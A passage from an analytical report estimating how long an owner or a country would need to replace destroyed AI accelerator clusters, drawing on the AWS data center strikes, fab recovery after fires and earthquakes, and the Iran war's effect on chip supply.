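The later dates come from Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. By mid-September, 28 weeks after the first strike, Amazon was still replacing infrastructure in the Emirates and had given no date for full service. In Bahrain, customers may have to wait at least ten months from the first strike just for the next update.

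Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that, according to Amazon, most had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still copy. An AI developer could do the same if it had both checkpoints and accelerators at another site.

The case supports planning for a building that stays closed for more than half a year. In all three scenarios in the table above, the building, not the chips, would limit recovery after an outage that long. The case also shows the risk of relying on early estimates, since an owner that trusted "at least a day" might have waited before looking for another hall.

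However, 28 weeks doesn't measure how long repairs take, because the region was at war and Amazon had good reason to hold back expensive equipment while another attack was possible. An owner that lost a cluster to an accidental fire in Texas could start repairs as soon as the site was safe. Amazon could also send its customers to other regions, which made repairs less urgent.

An ordinary server rack draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, while an AI rack draws more than 100, according to the Modern War Institute. The heavier cooling and power equipment in an AI hall could take longer to replace than the equipment in an ordinary data center.

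Amazon hasn't said how many servers it lost or how long the replacements took to arrive. The strikes therefore provide no evidence on how Nvidia would treat an owner that needed 100,000 accelerators at once.

### Would a reserve of spare accelerators help?

An owner could avoid the queue by keeping 100,000 spare accelerators at another site. The $4.3 billion figure used so far covers only the accelerators, not complete racks. Epoch AI cites an estimate of $3 million for a GB300 rack and a report that Apple paid $3.7–4 million. At $3–4 million each, the 1,390 racks needed would cost $4.2–5.6 billion. If the racks stay useful for three to six years, the typical range that Epoch AI gives, the reserve would lose $0.7–1.9 billion in value each year.

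Leaving the accelerators unused is even more expensive. Rented at $4 an hour each, they could earn about $3.5 billion a year before power and other running costs.

The time saved depends on whether the spare racks are in storage or already running. A stored rack takes about a week to install, and the table assumes that a finished hall is ready for it.

| Type of reserve | Weeks until all 100,000 are working for the owner | Weeks saved against a commercial diversion | Weeks saved against a new order |
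|---|---|---|---|
| Racks in storage | 11 | 7 | 25 |
| Racks already running other work | about 1 | 17 | 35 |

Storing spare racks is hard to justify. Getting 100,000 accelerators back 25 weeks earlier is worth about $1.7 billion at $4 an hour, less than half the rent lost by storing them for one year, so even an owner that lost a cluster every year wouldn't recover the cost through rent alone. If the chance of losing one is 1% a year, avoiding the delay would have to be worth about $350 billion to justify storage. An owner in a close race might value those months well above the market rent, but hardly at $350 billion.

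The reserve also becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If a company's fleet grew at that rate, a reserve equal to 10% of the fleet today would equal 3% after one year. Newer chips make it cheaper to rebuild the same computing power. The 28,600 Rubins that match the reserve in 8-bit computing would cost about $2.5 billion if each costs twice as much as a B300, compared with $4.3 billion for the B300s.

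In a shortage, however, old chips can keep their market value. According to Wccftech, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the price of renting an H100 had risen 20% since the start of 2026. But the Taiwanese financial site cnyes later reported SemiAnalysis data showing that contract prices for renting B300s and GB300s fell by up to 10% in November, the first monthly decline. A company that bought a reserve now might therefore be buying near the peak.

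Accelerators that are already running make a much better reserve. In normal years, the owner uses them for work that it can interrupt, such as small experiments. After a loss, it moves its most important training run to them and gives up only the interrupted work. They need a fast network, enough storage and a recent copy of the checkpoints, and engineers should test the move beforehand.

A smaller reserve could cover the first few weeks. Ten thousand accelerators in racks cost $420–560 million and could be running within two weeks, about seven weeks before a commercial diversion would supply the same number. For the remaining accelerators, an owner could sign an advance agreement with Nvidia or a server maker for first claim on finished racks after a disaster. This could remove most of the four weeks of negotiation without leaving any accelerators idle.

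## When chip production is disrupted as well

The middle estimates of 18 to 36 weeks assume that every chip factory keeps running. But a war or earthquake that destroyed a cluster could also cut chip production, as could a blockade or material shortage that began while the owner was waiting for replacements. Nvidia's weekly output, R, would then fall, and the owner would get a share of fewer accelerators.

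The next table repeats the middle estimates for 100,000 B300s with lower output. For a new order, lower output also lengthens the wait in the queue, from 22 weeks to 44 if Nvidia makes half as many accelerators.

| Output left | New order | Commercial diversion | Government priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 weeks | 18 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 50% | 61 weeks | 21 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 25% | 119 weeks | 35 weeks | 22 weeks |
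| 10% | 291 weeks | 75 weeks | 25 weeks |

If output fell to a tenth of normal, a single owner with government priority would hardly be delayed, because half of the remaining output would still be 7,500 accelerators a week, nearly as many as one crew can install. But a priority rating doesn't increase output. If ten owners each lost 100,000 accelerators and all had the same rating, they would have to share those 7,500 a week, and the last cluster would be complete after about 145 weeks.

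A commercial diversion would also be harder to arrange than the table suggests. If nobody knows when production will recover, a buyer might ask for a year's rent instead of three months'. That would be about $35,000 per accelerator, or 80% of its price.

The disruption soon reduces the world's stock of accelerators by more than the loss of the cluster does. A week without any production means 150,000 fewer accelerators. A year at half output means 3.9 million fewer, which is 39 times the number destroyed in the standard example.

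### When a stoppage reaches the buyer

If TSMC's wafer lines stop, new racks keep starting up for about 14 weeks, because the wafers it has already finished can still go through testing, packaging and rack assembly.

Suppose the production lines stop on the day of the loss and restart after 13 weeks, and all the unfinished wafers survive. An owner with a commercial diversion would have 60,000 accelerators running when deliveries stopped in week 14. The other 40,000 would arrive after a 13-week gap, and the cluster would be complete after 31 weeks instead of 18.

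If the unfinished wafers were ruined, TSMC would have to start again from blank wafers, which would lengthen the gap by as much as 14 weeks, to a total of 45 weeks. The condition of the wafers can therefore matter as much as the time needed to repair the machines.

A blockade that only stops shipping is easier to recover from, because finished packages pile up and can leave as soon as transport resumes. A long blockade would also keep out chemicals, gases and spare parts, so the factories would eventually have to stop.

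### The claim that AI hardware is slow to replace

Replacement time matters to the deterrence theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and two co-authors proposed in 2025. They expect states to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give one country overwhelming power, and consider such sabotage relatively easy. The threat of sabotage is a weak deterrent if the rival can rebuild quickly.

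In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that advanced AI chips depend on fragile supply chains, which a powerful state could block "for months or years". They give no calculation for that range. They hope MAIM would prevent superintelligent AI for some years, until states could agree on a system of verification, but they don't claim it would do so forever.

One owner would probably need months to replace a cluster while the factories are intact. Replacement could plausibly take years only if production is disrupted too, or if the loss is so large that replacing it takes a big part of the world's output. Unlike damage to a supply chain, a block delays new chips only while it lasts, plus the time needed to restart.

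### How new supply makes up for a one-time loss

A 2026 model estimates how much later the United States or China would reach a given level of AI if it lost much of its computing power or some of its chip production. The model takes the growth of the world's AI computing power from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) and bases each country's share mainly on Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the loss.

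Losing 50–90% of national computing power at once caused very little delay, because supply grows so quickly that most of the chips a country will have in a few years don't exist yet. Cutting chip production had a much larger effect, with a peak delay nearly ten times as long.

The tenfold difference is in AI timelines. It depends on how fast AI software improves and how much more chips speed up research, both of which are very uncertain. The finding that new supply soon outweighs a one-time loss is about replacement, and readers can check it with simple arithmetic.

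Let x be the share of a country's chips that is lost, g the factor by which its stock was due to grow each year, and f the share of the planned new chips that still arrives. The stock is back at its old size after

t = ln(1 + x/f) ÷ ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result in weeks. It counts computing power, not packages, and ignores old chips that wear out.

| Planned growth per year | 50% lost | 90% lost | 50% lost and new supply halved |
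|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 19 | 30 | 33 |
| 2.2-fold | 27 | 42 | 46 |
| 1.25-fold | 94 | 150 | 162 |

In each row, halving new supply after a 50% loss delays recovery slightly more than raising the loss from 50% to 90% does. This supports the conclusion from the model that continued production matters more than the size of the original loss.

Even after the country's stock returns to its old size, it remains below plan by the number of chips lost, as it would for a single owner that uses its own scheduled deliveries. This shortfall matters less as the stock grows. If the planned stock triples each year, a 90% loss would amount to about 3% of the planned stock after three years.

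### Giving the surviving chips to one project

The model also covers a scenario in which the government gives 90% of the surviving computing power, and 90% of all later supply, to the country's leading AI developer. The developer stops serving customers, which had taken up 37% of its computing power, and puts it all into research. Together, these changes nearly cancel the delay even when the country has lost both installed chips and production. After some of the smaller losses, the developer ends up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

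A simple example shows why. Suppose the developer had 10% of the national total before the loss:

| National loss | Developer's computing power afterward, as a share of the old national total | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% |

Even after a 90% loss, the developer would have almost as much computing power as before, while everyone else would have almost none. Hospitals, banks, other companies and the developer's own customers would lose most of their AI services.

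This reassigns existing chips rather than replacing the destroyed ones. It would take longer in practice than in the model, because the chips are scattered and of different types and the legal powers are untested. Still, the example shows that a project can regain its computing capacity long before its country does.

### What the quick recovery depends on

The first assumption is that someone will keep paying for replacements. If a country with 20 million H100-equivalents lost half of them, it would need 4 million B300s to replace the lost computing power. At $43,000 each, the chips would cost $172 billion, excluding racks and buildings. That is about 1.6 times Nvidia's data-center revenue in its latest quarter, and supplying the chips would take all of Nvidia's output for 27 weeks.

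Private investors might not want to pay for that while another attack was possible, especially without insurance against war damage. The model assumes that the country keeps to its original construction schedule, which implies that the government provides the money wherever investors hesitate. A government might well do so for a project it considered vital, but it would be less likely to do so for ordinary cloud capacity.

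The assumption that supply will keep growing is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. But Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts current growth at about 2.2-fold a year, down from 3.4-fold in the past, and projects only 1.25-fold by 2031. It attributes the slowdown mainly to a shortage of the advanced scanners that print circuits on wafers.

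If that forecast is right, a country that lost half its chips in 2031 would need 94 weeks to get back to its old level, compared with 27 today (see the table). Because of the scanner shortage, a fab that had lost its scanners would also have to compete for replacements with every fab under construction.

The model also assumes that software keeps improving, which can reduce the number of chips an owner needs for the same result. If a new method halves the computing a training run requires, an owner that lost half its accelerators can still finish the run in the original time. However, its rivals may have the same method and all their chips.

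### How fast damaged factories have restarted

Factories have recovered quickly from several recent accidents:

| Event | Damage | First recovery | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renesas fire, March 2021 | 23 machines and a contaminated clean room | Production restarts after 29 days | 97 days |
| Taiwan earthquake, April 2024 | Some wafers scrapped | Over 70% of machines back within 10 hours | End of the third day |
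| Taiwan earthquake, January 2025 | Some wafers scrapped | Not reported | A few days |

Renesas is a Japanese company that makes many of the world's car chips. Its *UPDATE 5* (2021) reported that the clean room at its Naka plant was operating again three weeks after a small fire. About 1,600 people took part in the repairs, including staff from carmakers and equipment suppliers (SemiMedia, 2021). They cleaned the floors, walls and ceilings and replaced the air filters.

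The first damage count, reported by SemiMedia, was 11 machines, or about 2% of the equipment in the building. The fire burned about 5% of the clean room on that floor. Verdict later put the number of destroyed machines at 23. The whole line still stopped for a month, because soot can ruin wafers far from the fire and every wafer has to pass through many types of machine.

Renesas met its target of restarting within a month but took longer than planned to reach full production. It first aimed for the end of May, but capacity was only at 88% by then. It moved the target to mid-June and reached full production on June 24. In *UPDATE 10* (2021), Renesas expected shipments to return to normal only around the third week of July, four months after the fire. In the meantime, other production lines made some of the missing chips.

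A fab that recovered as quickly as Renesas's did would restart after about four weeks. If TSMC lost all of its unfinished B300 wafers and restarted that quickly, deliveries would stop for about 18 weeks, and a commercial diversion would take 36 weeks instead of 18. A fire in one building would do less harm because TSMC can run the same process at several sites.

The earthquakes caused much shorter stoppages. The April 2024 earthquake, at magnitude 7.2, was the largest in the region in 25 years. According to the brokerage Moomoo's summary of a TSMC filing, TSMC had no power outages or structural damage, and its most advanced scanners were unharmed. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* put the loss at about NT$3 billion after insurance.

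The January 2025 earthquake was weaker (magnitude 6.4) but cost TSMC more. TSMC's *January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake* (2025) estimated the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, or 1.8% of that month's revenue, and left the outlook for the year unchanged. Production returned to normal within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

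TrendForce converts the loss to about $161 million. That would buy roughly 9,200 finished 5 nm wafers at $17,500 each, more than the 6,300 in the standard example. The comparison is rough, because TSMC doesn't break down the loss and many of the scrapped wafers were probably unfinished. But it suggests that TSMC can lose as many wafers as a large cluster needs and still meet its plans for the year.

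A war would be much harder to recover from. After all three events, the buildings were still standing, roads and ports were open, and equipment makers abroad could send parts and engineers. Nobody had to worry that repaired machines would be destroyed again. In a war, a factory might lose its power supply, its imports and part of its workforce at the same time, and foreign engineers might refuse to come. Amazon's damaged data centers in the Gulf show how long a company may delay full repairs under those conditions.

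New machines would be slow to arrive too, since packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to deliver even in peacetime. Renesas had to replace only a small part of its equipment, and its chips are made on older processes than the B300's. TSMC didn't have to replace any advanced scanners after the earthquakes, so they provide no evidence of how long that would take. A Chinese owner that relied on Huawei would be less exposed to a stoppage in Taiwan, but would still be limited by China's small chip output.

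### What the Iran war did to chip supply

The Iran war, which began at the end of February 2026, cut off materials without damaging chip factories. It mostly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) examined what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months and rated the risk to Asian chip factories as low.

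Gas was the more obvious concern. The closure disrupted about 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas, and gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea each get 30–40% of their electricity from gas.

However, electricity is a small cost for a chipmaker. TSMC used about 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, or 8% of Taiwan's electricity, and paid roughly $3 billion for it, less than 3% of its revenue. A tenfold price increase would have raised the bill to about 30% of revenue, which TSMC could still have covered from its operating margin of more than 50%. Epoch AI therefore concludes that prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production.

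An electricity shortage would be more dangerous than high prices because it could stop fabs from running. Epoch AI expects that Taiwan and South Korea would ration electricity to other businesses before fabs. Taiwan's government said that a major gas-producing country had promised to meet Taiwan's needs.

Helium was the other concern. Chipmakers use it to cool wafers and as an inert gas, and about a third of the world's supply comes from the Gulf. By one estimate, the chip industry uses 24% of all helium. The remaining two-thirds of supply would be almost three times what chipmakers need, but they would have to outbid other users and get the gas to their factories in time. South Korea said its reserves would last through June, and SK hynix and Samsung were trying to get more from the United States.

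Production figures since then fit Epoch AI's forecast. TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers kept rising through the third quarter, and Nvidia's sales reached a record. Higher prices explain some of that growth, but a serious shortage of power or helium would probably have shown up in the results.

The war could still affect replacement through funding and demand. Gulf investors reportedly committed up to $300 billion to AI, and lower oil exports leave them with less to invest. Epoch AI estimates that they actually invest tens of billions of dollars a year. Total AI investment may soon exceed $1 trillion, so most large owners could find other funding. A smaller owner that depended on Gulf investors might not be able to pay for a replacement cluster.

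Higher energy costs could also lead companies to cancel some planned data centers in Europe and Asia. Nvidia could then offer the accelerators meant for those sites to an owner waiting for replacements.

Epoch AI's conclusion assumes that the war doesn't escalate dramatically or spread to other regions. Chipmakers could outbid other buyers because gas and helium were scarce but still for sale. If the places where the chips are made were blockaded, chipmakers couldn't get the materials in by bidding more.
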